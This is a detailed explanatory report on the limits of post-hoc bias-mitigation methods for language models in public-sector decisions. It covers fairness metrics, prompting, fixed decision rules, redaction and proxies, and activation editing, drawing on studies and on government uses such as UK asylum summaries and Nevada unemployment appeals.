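# Limits of post-hoc bias-mitigation tools for large language models in high-stakes public-sector decisions

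## Language models in government decisions, and what counts as bias

Post-hoc bias mitigation means correcting a language model for bias after its original training. Public agencies depend on it because they seldom train their own large models. A ministry or council typically takes a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI or Google, applies it to files about asylum, benefits or social care, and must then deal with any unequal treatment that results. The agency can reword the model's instructions, remove names from the files, screen the output, move a decision cut-off, or train the model a little further on chosen examples. Residual bias is the unequal treatment of groups that remains after such a correction. How much remains depends on where in the process the correction acts and which kind of unfairness the agency chose to measure.

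A large language model is a program that produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights) until the program predicts the next word well. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. The program converts the user's text into a series of intermediate numbers (the activations) and uses them to compute a probability for every possible next word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. No step applies a rule about who qualifies for asylum. When the model summarises an interview, it produces words that its training made likely, given that interview. The training text contains a great deal of writing in which doctors are men and nurses are women, an example from the UK government's guidance note *AI Insights* (2026).

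A language model can be used at several stages of a decision about a person. It can summarise the file or extract facts from it, sort or score the case, recommend an outcome, or draft the letter that tells the person the result. An official usually signs the final decision.

### Where agencies use them

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has one of the better documented systems. Since April 2026 its caseworkers have had a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation, which condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview into a short document. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a report on a six-month investigation by the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights campaign. The caseworker decides the claim. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, stated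 that decision-makers must read all the evidence first. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign briefing, object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the summary against the transcript. Both statements can be true, and a caseworker may read the whole transcript with the summary's version of the story already in mind.

There is little evidence on the quality of the summaries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a pilot in which specialists checked every summary before use and withdrew 9% for errors or missing information. Alsherif and Deen also cite the 23% of caseworkers who lacked full confidence in the summaries, but the survey drew only 26 replies, so this is about six people. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on official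 disclosures, reports that specialists have checked 203 summaries since the full launch. Of these, 139 passed and 45 failed, while the other 19 are unexplained. The 22% failure rate is much higher than the pilot's 9%, but the specialists now use different criteria.

None of these figures measures bias. The Home Office did compare outcomes with and without the tool for the most common nationality in the pilot and found no significant difference, but it had too few cases to do the same for every characteristic. A summary can also disadvantage a group by leaving out more of what matters for some claimants than for others, which a check for false statements would miss. The Home Office's marking form scores whether a summary omitted the most important facts, but Illingworth reports that a low score on that item cannot make the summary fail.

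English councils use language models at an earlier stage, when the record is created. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes dozens of councils piloting software that records a social care assessment, transcribes it and summarises it into a standard template. One such tool was used by 85 local authorities in 2025, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute across 17 authorities. The social worker remains responsible for the record and for what follows from it. Some of those interviewed spent a few minutes checking the output, while others spent hours. They had caught serious mistakes, including false reports of suicidal thoughts. Parker worries that they would miss a slight but persistent gender bias in the summaries, the kind of bias that a study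 of London care records set out to measure.

In Nevada, the model comes much closer to making the decision. When someone appeals a ruling on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a decision. *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a March 2026 article in The Nevada Independent, described a Google system that would process the hearing evidence and the relevant law and then draft the ruling, which the referee must approve. The agency expected to start within weeks, and an opinion piece in the same publication describes the tool as already rolled out. The contract requires a 90% success rate, meaning that state workers judge nine in ten rulings to be correct. This requirement measures overall accuracy, so the system could meet it and still be quite unfair to one group. If 800 of 1,000 appeals come from one group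 and 200 from another, the system reaches 90% by getting 95% right for the larger group and 70% for the smaller.

Other systems only sort documents. The UK's benefits ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), runs about 25,000 scanned letters a day through a model that flags people who may need urgent help, for instance because a letter mentions self-harm. Staff then look at the letter and decide whether to step in. The DWP's official record, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025), states that the tool has no influence on entitlement to benefits. The ministry calls the model, BART, a large language model, though it is very small by current standards. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ambitious use in Canada, tracking families' progress from a child welfare agency's case notes with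 Meta's Llama 3.1. The model could help to signal progress on a case, but it failed on cases that depended on a social worker's discretion, which is where the staff would have wanted help.

Decisions like these are high-stakes partly because a person can lose an income, help with daily care, or the right to stay in the country. Private companies can cause large losses too, but a customer refused by one bank can try another, whereas an asylum claimant has no alternative to the Home Office. Because the state has this power, it normally owes people reasons for its decisions and a way to appeal. Language models can weaken both. Asylum claimants may correct the record of their interview, as Illingworth points out, but they never see the summary, and the Open Rights Group found that officials do not tell them that a model wrote one. In Nevada, the model drafts the ruling on the appeal, so a biased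 draft would weaken the process meant to correct earlier mistakes.

### What counts as bias

People use the word "bias" for two different kinds of harm. *AI Insights* distinguishes allocational harm, where a group gets fewer approvals, less care or more investigations than it should, from representational harm, where a model demeans, stereotypes or ignores a group. The same errors can cause both. The guidance lists the higher error rates of speech recognition for Black speakers as a representational harm, but if a council used speech recognition to transcribe care assessments, those errors would also corrupt the records on which people's care depends.

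Bias can also be classified as intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic bias is bias in a model's associations and word probabilities, apart from any particular use. A typical test gives the model a sentence with a gap after a mention of a physician and compares the probabilities it assigns to "he" and "she". Extrinsic bias is bias in the results of a task, such as who gets approved. An agency should care mainly about extrinsic bias, because those results are what affect applicants. Intrinsic tests are easier to run, but a correction can improve a model's score on them without changing the decisions.

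Discrimination law restricts unequal treatment based on protected characteristics, which include sex, race, age, disability and religion. A model can treat people unequally even when the file doesn't state the characteristic, because a proxy, such as a first name, a postcode or a college, can reveal it.

To say that a system treats two groups unequally, someone has to choose a measure, and the measures can give opposite verdicts on the same system. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag applications that may contain an error, and sends every flagged application to an investigator. Suppose also that the agency later learns which applications really did contain one. These are invented results for two groups of 1,000 applicants:

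| | Error, flagged (true flag) | No error, flagged (false flag) | Error, not flagged | No error, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 90 | 20 | 810 |
| Group B | 160 | 80 | 40 | 720 |

The base rate, the share of a group whose applications contain an error, is 10% in group A and 20% in group B.

Statistical parity holds when each group receives a given decision at the same rate: P(flag | group A) = P(flag | group B), where the bar means "among". The model flags 170 of 1,000 people in group A and 240 of 1,000 in group B, or 17% against 24%, so statistical parity fails. The usual objection to this measure is that it ignores who actually made an error. But that is also an advantage when the records of past errors are suspect, as they would be if investigators had spent years looking harder at group B and so found more errors there.

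The false positive rate, P(flag | no error), is the share of people flagged among those who have done nothing wrong. It is 90 out of 900 for group A and 80 out of 800 for group B. Both rates are 10%, so by this measure the system treats the two groups equally.

The false discovery rate, P(no error | flag), is the share of flagged people who have done nothing wrong. It is 90 out of 170 in group A, or 53%, and 80 out of 240 in group B, or 33%. People often confuse it with the false positive rate, P(flag | no error), which is the same for both groups here even though their false discovery rates differ by 20 percentage points. This gap comes from the difference in base rates, and adjusting the cut-offs to close it generally opens a gap in another measure.

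Equal opportunity holds when the people who merit the good outcome receive it at the same rate in each group. In the table, the good outcome is avoiding investigation, and the people who merit it are those without an error. The rate is 90% in both groups (810 of 900 in group A and 720 of 800 in group B), so both have a false positive rate of 10%. With a tool like the DWP's scanner, a flag brings help, so the relevant rate is P(flag | needs help), and the worst error is missing a vulnerable person. *AI Insights* describes equal opportunity more loosely, as consistent error rates across groups, without specifying which errors. An agency that reports equal opportunity should first state which outcome it considers good.

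All of these rates are calculated from yes-or-no decisions, and a summary of an asylum interview isn't one. Counterfactual fairness is easier to extend to text because it concerns a single person. It holds when the decision would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group. Strictly, this means imagining a whole different life, since someone's sex or race may have affected their schooling, job and medical history. Agencies can't observe that life, but they can run a counterfactual test, which changes only the person's apparent group in the file and checks whether the output changes.

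*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) presents a large set of such tests for chatbots. In one, a company founder asks for an email proposing how to divide the shares among three founders. Grok 4 proposed 40% for the founder making the request when he was male, but 33% each when the founder was female. Every model tested showed bias in some scenarios. Because Staab and colleagues searched for questions that provoke bias and kept the ones that worked, their result shows that such failures exist but not how common they are in everyday use, let alone in government casework.

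Their method does offer two lessons for an agency. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so they collected three answers to each version before comparing versions. An agency that compares single answers may mistake random variation for bias. They also had to score whether the group was relevant to the question, because sometimes the answer should change with the group. For example, if an asylum claimant fled persecution for being a Christian, a summary that stayed the same when the file named another religion would be useless.

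### Where the corrections act

Each correction acts at a particular stage of handling a case. In an invented example, a woman named Shabana Akhtar claims disability benefit. Her file holds an application form, a doctor's letter and the transcript of a telephone interview. The agency wants a one-page summary and a score for how likely the claim is to contain an error.

The agency's software sends the file to the model together with a standing instruction that describes the task. The easiest correction is to change this instruction, for example by adding that the model should disregard sex and ethnicity. The next easiest is to change the input. Other software can delete the name, title and date of birth before the model processes the file, much as the DWP redacts personal data from each letter before its scanner runs. The remaining text may still reveal the person's sex, for example if the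 doctor's letter mentions a maternity ward.

While the model processes the file, it computes numbers called activations. An engineer with access to the model's internals can look for the pattern in them that tracks a claimant's sex and suppress it. After the model produces its output, a filter can screen the summary for stereotyped language and block it or pass it to a person for review, and another program can rewrite it. The score is the last step before an official opens Akhtar's file. The agency chooses the cut-off above which a claim goes to an investigator, and it can move that cut-off or adjust the scores. The DWP tuned its scanner's thresholds after staff had reviewed the results by hand, but it did so to improve accuracy and reports no comparison between groups.

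An agency can make two more corrections before her claim arrives, both when it adapts a bought model to its own work by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as several thousand past claims. The agency can correct the data in those examples, or it can choose the examples and the training method to change the model's weights in a particular direction. *AI Insights* rates the bias reduction from instructions and filters as "moderate" and from fine-tuning as "high", but gives no figures.

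Reweighting makes some past cases in the adaptation data count more than others during training, so that, for instance, the model doesn't learn from old files that one group's claims usually deserve suspicion. Textbooks class it as a training-data method, separate from corrections to a finished model. It is still a post-hoc tool when an agency uses it to adapt a model whose original training is over. Amsterdam tried reweighting in a welfare pilot.

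## Instructions and structured decision procedures

The easiest way to try to correct bias in a language model is to add a sentence or two to its standing instruction telling it not to discriminate. This requires no access to the model's weights, so an agency can do it even with a closed model, which it uses through a supplier's service and cannot inspect or change. Engineers call the whole text the model receives, instruction and case file together, the prompt.

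Like any other text in the prompt, an anti-bias instruction shifts the probabilities of the words that follow. Nothing in the model then checks that the answer complies with the instruction. The size of the shift depends on the rest of the prompt, so an agency can only determine it by testing.

The instruction can cite the law and the consequences of breaking it. The prompt can include worked examples, balanced so that they don't repeat a stereotype. The prompt can also tell the model to reason step by step before answering, or to answer, criticise its own answer and try again (self-correction). A more radical change is to use the model only to extract facts from the file and to apply a fixed rule to make the decision.

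### Simple tests and realistic ones

In 2023, such instructions seemed to nearly eliminate bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell et al., 2023) tested Claude 2 on 70 short scenarios, each ending in a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to grant a work visa, parole or welfare. It varied the person's age, sex and race and recorded how the probability of a "yes" changed. Its discrimination score is the difference in the log-odds of a "yes", ln(p/(1−p)), between one group and a reference group, so zero means equal treatment. Legal warnings and instructions to ignore demographic details cut the score to about 0.15. At that score, if the reference group has a 50% chance of a "yes", the other group has about a 54% chance.

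A model that approved everyone would also show no gap but would be useless. Tamkin and colleagues therefore compared the new decisions with the original ones and found a correlation of about 92%, so the model still distinguished strong cases from weak ones.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that this success was fragile. In a counterfactual test, they gave a model 111 real résumés of IT workers, each under different names and pronouns, and asked whether the employer should interview the candidate.

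Every prompt carried one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, warned of legal trouble and forbade both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to look for hidden assumptions, such as a requirement that the job doesn't need. The longest was a three-paragraph statement on fair hiring.

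With nothing else added, the instructions kept gaps in interview rates to about 2 percentage points or less in the four open models tested. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer would include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture copied from a public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. With these additions, the gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the same four instructions, and up to 15 points for some individual combinations of model, context and instruction. Adding only text from Meta's careers page widened the gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11, and produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

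The gap caused by the Meta text disappeared when the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of step-by-step reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also included the top-10% rule.

Part of the increase may reflect how many people the models accepted. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting but only 40% in the realistic one, and when a model accepts nearly everyone, acceptance rates can't differ much between groups. This can't explain the whole increase, because Mistral's gap still more than doubles in log-odds, a scale that largely corrects for the difference in overall acceptance. Still, an agency that tests its model on easy approvals could badly underestimate the gap that will appear when places are scarce, as they are in social housing.

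A government prompt would contain similar material, such as the agency's name, its policy guidance and perhaps a limit on the number of awards. Karvonen and Marks tested only hiring, so the size of the effect on benefit or asylum claims is unknown. The Home Office uses GPT-4o, one of the affected models, to write its asylum summaries, though writing a summary is a different task from giving a yes or no.

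### Which groups gain

Every gap in these experiments favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gap, but the gap stayed about the same size after they deleted that language. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) likewise found gender bias in five of seven models' hiring decisions, always in favour of women.

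Other studies, however, have found penalties against minority applicants. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists several, some of which assessed applications one at a time, as did studies that found favouritism. The age of the model explains some of the disagreement. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between generations, from favouring White names to favouring minority names, with signs of a later move towards neutrality. The supplier matters too. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), the base version of GLM 4 favoured Black candidates, while the base version of Gemma 3 penalised them.

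Wording can also reverse the direction of bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advertisement led models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit led them to favour White candidates. This is hard to reconcile with Karvonen and Marks's deletion test, although that test used commercial models rather than open ones.

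*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) covered 29 models and 177 occupations and found an advantage for female and Black candidates but a penalty for disabled ones. For a benefits agency, the disability penalty may be the most worrying result. An official who had read only about race and sex might assume that newer models favour disadvantaged groups, and never test for a disability penalty. The direction of a bias also affects how to write the instruction, because telling a model to take special care not to disadvantage a group could widen a gap that already favours that group.

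Tests on current models are more reassuring, but they leave out the conditions that produced bias in earlier tests. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, credit files and emergency patients' details, changing only the names. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 points. However, the prompts were minimal, with no company details and no anti-bias instruction. Karvonen and Marks also found very little bias in their simple setting, so this result doesn't show that the gaps would remain small in a realistic one.

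The models also tended to identify openly matched comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, doing so 89% of the time when Vohra and Ravikiran asked what the comparison was for. The rate fell to 2% when the applications differed in quality as well as in name. This disguised version showed no racial gap either, and for hiring it was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as one reported earlier for charitable aid.

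That earlier result came from *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which is closer to welfare because it concerns requests for financial help. Models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of these claimants when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. On the original aid requests, their models showed both effects in the same direction as before, but too weakly to rule out chance.

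The order of the candidates also affects the answer in side-by-side comparisons. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) forced six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to choose between equally qualified candidates. All six favoured whoever came first. An agency's software can run each comparison in both orders and send the case to an official if the answer changes.

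### What prompting leaves in place

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the bias in a model's raw word associations survives once a user gives it a task. The model had to decide whom a pronoun refers to in a standard set of sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun, similar to "The carpenter thanked the nurse because she had finished early." For each occupation, the researchers measured how much more often the model picked it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They measured this once from the model's raw word probabilities, to capture intrinsic bias, and again with the sentence presented as a multiple-choice question.

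Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more in all four models. The pattern of bias across occupations therefore stayed nearly the same, but its overall size could still have changed, because correlation ignores size. Suppose four occupations have scores of 40, 20, −20 and −40 before prompting, and 18, 9, −9 and −18 afterwards. The correlation is exactly 1, yet the average bias, ignoring the signs, has fallen from 30 to 13.5. Llama 3 70B showed a similar change, with its average bias falling from about 22% to 10%. The multiple-choice question alone caused this drop, without any anti-bias instruction.

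Sivakumar and colleagues then tried methods designed to reduce bias. These are their results for Llama 3 8B, where accuracy means the share of unambiguous sentences that the model resolved correctly:

| Prompt | Average bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question only | 27.8% | 94.9% |
| With an anti-bias instruction | 25.8% | 94.2% |
| Self-correction: explain the stereotypes, then answer | 29.0% | 94.0% |
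| Self-correction: answer, then reconsider | 29.6% | 93.6% |
| With 100 balanced examples | 18.3% | 83.1% |
| With neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7% | 90.3% |
| With a statement that reverses the stereotype for most people | 9.3% | 96.0% |

The instruction barely reduced the bias, and self-correction made it slightly worse. Balanced examples removed about a third of the bias but lowered accuracy by nearly 12 points. The placeholders and the reversed stereotype worked far better on this model, though the placeholders left the pattern almost intact in Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B, where the correlation stayed above 0.9. Reversing the stereotype means telling the model things like "most drummers are women", so an agency would have to know every relevant stereotype in advance and put false statements into the prompts for real cases.

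These percentages come from pronoun puzzles given to fairly old models, so they are weak evidence about benefit decisions. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on marking students' work in mathematics, programming and essay writing, which is closer to assessing an application. The prompt told the models not to penalise informal or non-standard English, but both models' marks still depended on writing style, with effects from medium to very large. In applications to a public agency, style can act as a proxy for nationality or schooling, and claimants writing in a second language can't easily disguise their style.

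### Where better prompts helped

The best evidence in favour of instructions comes from *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025), a study conducted with the UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security. Huijzer and Chen adapted Tamkin and colleagues' 70 scenarios, translated them into Dutch, and gave the English and Dutch versions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, varying the person described across six backgrounds, two sexes and three ages. For each scenario, they measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest probability of a "yes".

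The most effective prompt stated rules of equal treatment, told the model to act as an expert in unbiased decisions, and listed steps for it to follow. It reduced the gap by about 27% on average, so a 10-point gap would shrink to about 7. All five anti-bias prompts reduced bias in English on GPT-4o, but not all of them did on GPT-3.5. Perhaps instructions work better as models get better at following them, though two models from one company are weak evidence.

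The average also hides differences between cases. The prompts reduced the gap by about 15% when the text stated the person's sex and background, but by only 9% when a name was the only clue, as it often is in a case file. Bias was also concentrated in borderline cases, where a recommendation is most likely to sway an official. With the characteristics stated in English, GPT-4o was at least 95% sure of its answer in 52 of the 70 scenarios. Before any correction, the gap between the most and least favoured backgrounds was 10.2 points in the 18 where it was less sure, compared with 2.6 points over all 70.

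Huijzer and Chen also had the models summarise each scenario, removed the words that revealed the person's group, and then asked for a decision based on the summary alone. The person's group made almost no difference to the decisions. This is encouraging for tools like the Home Office's, but the scenarios averaged only 120 words, and a summary of a 50-page interview has to leave out much more.

Even a good prompt's effect can depend on how the question is worded. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) presented the same scenarios in two versions, asking the model either whether to approve a request or whether to reject it. Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men in one version and the reverse in the other. Existing anti-bias prompts sometimes reduced the bias in these decisions and sometimes increased it.

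A longer procedure from Lim and colleagues reduced bias more consistently across eight models, most of them small. The model answers the question, restates it in the opposite form, writes a guideline for treating both forms fairly, and then revises its answer. This requires four calls to the model for every case. The procedure is a kind of self-correction, which failed in Sivakumar and colleagues' tests, but here the model has a second version of the question to compare with the first.

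### Letting a fixed rule decide

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) took the decision away from the model. In their method, structured decomposition, the model fills in a short form from the file and an ordinary program applies a fixed rule to it. For a loan, the model records whether the applicant's credit is good, fair or poor, whether their job is stable, and whether their debts are low, medium or high. The program gives two points for good credit, one for a stable job and one for low debts, and approves anyone with at least two points. The form has no field for the applicant's name, so the rule cannot use it.

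They tested 3,000 short cases in ten fields, changing one supposedly irrelevant detail at a time and counting how often the decision flipped. Demographic changes altered a name or a stated group. Authority changes altered a source's prestige, for example by attributing a study to Harvard or to a community college. Framing changes restated the same fact, so that "95% survived" became "5% died".

When eleven models made decisions without a fixed rule, demographic changes flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, authority changes 5.8% and framing changes 5.0%. Basu and Chakraborty also found that trivial edits, such as different punctuation, flipped about 5%. Because the demographic figure is smaller than that, the test can't show that a fixed rule reduces demographic bias on average, though it can measure the rule's effect on authority and framing bias.

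Those results were mixed. The overall flip rate fell in seven of the nine models that they tested with the fixed rule, from 5.5% to zero in Kimi K2.5 and from 5.3% to 0.2% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 1.3%, while GPT-5.2 got worse, rising from 3.7% to 6.2%. The differences between fields were even larger:

| Field and change | Flips when the model decides | Flips when the rule decides |
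|---|---|---|
| Hiring, demographic | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Hiring, authority | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Hiring, framing | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Finance, authority | 22.6% | 10.3% |
| Finance, framing | 20.4% | 10.0% |
| Education, authority | 0.9% | 12.2% |
| Education, framing | 0.0% | 16.3% |

In education, which here meant admissions, the fixed rule introduced a problem that the models hadn't had. Basu and Chakraborty attribute GPT-5.2's poor result to inconsistent extraction, which may also explain the problem in admissions. A rule with sharp boundaries magnifies small differences in how the model reads a file. For example, a loan applicant with fair credit, a stable job and low debts scores two points and gets the loan. If a change of wording leads the model to record the same debts as medium, the score drops to one and the program rejects the application.

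Authority and framing effects matter to a public agency even though neither directly concerns a protected characteristic. If a model gives more weight to a letter from a famous hospital, claimants who can reach such a hospital will do better, and some groups may be less able to reach one than others.

Real cases may also be harder than invented ones. Basu and Chakraborty built 200 pairs of criminal cases from Florida court data and had GPT-5.2 decide them without a fixed rule. Changing the defendant's name or race flipped 7.5% of decisions, about twice the 3.7% that the eleven models averaged on invented criminal cases. With only 200 pairs, though, the true rate could plausibly be between 4.6% and 12%, a range that includes the noise level.

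A fixed rule is useful to government because officials can read it, publish it and point to it when explaining a refusal. But writing one is feasible for a benefit with a points system and much harder for an asylum claim that depends on whether the claimant is telling the truth. The Canadian child welfare trial had the same difficulty with cases that depended on discretion. Even where a rule exists, the model still reads the whole file, including the name, while it fills in the form. If the name affects whether the model records a job as stable, the form is biased before the rule is applied.

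## Removing group information from case files and from the model

If an agency can't rely on a model's output to be unaffected by a person's group, it can try to remove the group information. It can delete names, pronouns and other markers from the case file, or edit the model's activations.

### Redaction and proxies

Redaction works with any model, including a closed one, and removes the most obvious clues, but proxies remain. To test how much one proxy can matter, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities, Washington and Atlanta.

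The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges when the prompt included Meta's company text, despite the anti-bias instructions. The gaps reached 7.6 percentage points across this test and another based on General Motors. A college also signals prestige, so race may not explain the whole gap. The best evidence that race mattered comes from an edit to the models' activations. Karvonen and Marks had built the edit from names alone, but it also shrank the college gap.

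More ordinary details can have the same effect. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés written for Singapore. The variants had no names but differed in languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering. Languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped to reveal gender. These details also affected which candidates the models preferred. *Beyond the Name* (2026) argues that earlier tests of this kind examined the clues in a fixed order, with language last, and so never measured the other clues by themselves.

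Redaction is harder still in some languages. In German, most job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, so a woman who writes that she worked as a "Lehrerin" (teacher) reveals her sex. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender was still recoverable from German résumés after both anonymisation and gender-neutral rewriting.

Many proxies for group membership are also evidence, so an agency that keeps deleting them may remove information it needs for the decision. Knowing a language may qualify someone for a job, and an asylum claim may rest entirely on the claimant's religion, home town and political activities.

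Redaction also makes the usual counterfactual test useless. If an agency swaps the name on a file and its software then deletes the name, the model receives two identical files, and any difference in its answers is random. The test would show no bias even if the model penalised everyone who mentioned a mosque. To test a redacted system, the agency has to vary the proxies left in the file.

### Rewriting prejudiced notes

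Case files also contain other people's opinions of the claimant, which remain after the claimant's name is deleted. A disability claim, for example, usually includes letters from doctors. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how the tone of medical notes affects a model's decisions. The notes described invented patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, four conditions that often attract prejudice. Each note had a neutral version and several versions with up to 21 stigmatising phrases, all with the same medical facts. For instance, a patient who still had 10/10 pain in the neutral version was "insisting" that he did in the stigmatising one.

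Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment options, scored from 0 (most dismissive) to 100 (most comprehensive). All nine moved towards less treatment when the patient's notes used stigmatising language, and a single sentence was enough to shift decisions. The wording had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, sex or race. More treatment isn't always better, but the medical facts were identical, so the wording shouldn't have changed the decision.

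Huang and colleagues then asked models to rewrite the notes in neutral language, keeping every medical fact, and to decide from the rewritten version. This did not restore the original decisions. Having the model reason at length before answering worked better, but helped only partly. They concluded that models are poor at spotting the language that sways them. They tested rewriting only on the most biased model for each condition, and each model rewrote the notes for itself, so a different model might do the rewriting better.

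If doctors express more doubt about pain in some groups than in others, the model will pass that inequality on, even when nothing in the file indicates the patient's group.

### Editing the activations

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, it represents every word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in space. If the average point for texts about women is some distance from the average point for texts about men, the difference between the two gives a direction that tracks sex.

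Affine concept editing, the method Karvonen and Marks used, moves every point to the middle along this direction and leaves its position in all other directions alone. At each layer it takes four steps:

1. Run the model on texts about each group and average the activations. Call the two averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation σ, which measures how much that number normally varies: d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε). The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Then divide d by its own length to get a direction of length 1: u = d / ‖d‖.
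3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along this direction: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u). The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, which gives a point's position along u.
4. Move each new activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with averages r₊ = (14, 7) and r₋ = (2, 1), and σ = (16, 6). The difference between the averages is (12, 6). Dividing it by σ gives (0.75, 1), and dividing that by its length, 1.25, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 14 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 14 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along u, so the midpoint b is 8.

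If a new applicant's activation is v = (15, 5), its position along u is 15 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 13, which is 5 beyond the midpoint. The edit subtracts 5u = (3, 4), leaving v′ = (12, 1), whose position along u is 8. The edit moves every other applicant's activation to 8 along u as well.

Setting the position to zero would be simpler, but in this example zero lies outside the range between the two groups' averages, so the model would receive unusual activations. Karvonen and Marks found in early trials that zeroing left Google's Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

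They applied the edit for race and sex together, at every layer and every word. They calculated the directions from Tamkin and colleagues' short invented scenarios, then tested the edited models on the real résumés. The edit still worked, even though the résumés were quite unlike the scenarios. Gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5, in the same realistic settings where instructions had failed.

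The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. It also changed how many people the models accepted. In the realistic setting, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit probably also made this model more lenient in general, because raising one of two equal-sized groups to the other's level moves the overall rate by only half the gap between them. A benefits agency would need to check for added leniency, because it would change the number of awards.

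The evidence is also narrow. The study tested four open models, with weights anyone can download, because the method requires access to the activations. The task was hiring for IT jobs, and the groups were Black and White, male and female. The study did not test removing age or disability. The midpoint is defined for two groups, so an agency dealing with dozens of nationalities would need a more complicated version.

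### When the edit doesn't transfer

An earlier attempt was less successful. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) studied two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which decided on short, invented university and job applications. Each applicant's name suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or White.

Nguyen and Tan searched for a part of the activations that controlled the effect of race on the decision, instead of subtracting averages. Copying this part from one applicant's activations into another's should change the decision as though the two had swapped names. In Gemma, they found a set of 500 dimensions, out of 2,048, for which this worked about 85% of the time. They then replaced each applicant's values in those dimensions with the average over all four races.

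The edit reduced Gemma's bias by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring, measured by how much decisions varied with race for identical qualifications. In admissions, the acceptance rate for Black applicants rose from 50% to 63%, while the rate for White applicants fell from 62% to 58%. This overshot slightly, leaving White applicants with the lowest rate of the four groups. In Llama, the edit reduced bias by 32% in admissions and failed in hiring.

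Nguyen and Tan next applied the edit from the admissions task to other settings. It still worked on Gemma's hiring decisions. But when they presented the same kind of university application as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edited model rejected nearly everyone, with acceptance rates falling from 37–44% to 1–5%. The bias score still fell by two-thirds because so few people got in, so an agency that monitored only that score would have counted the edit as a success.

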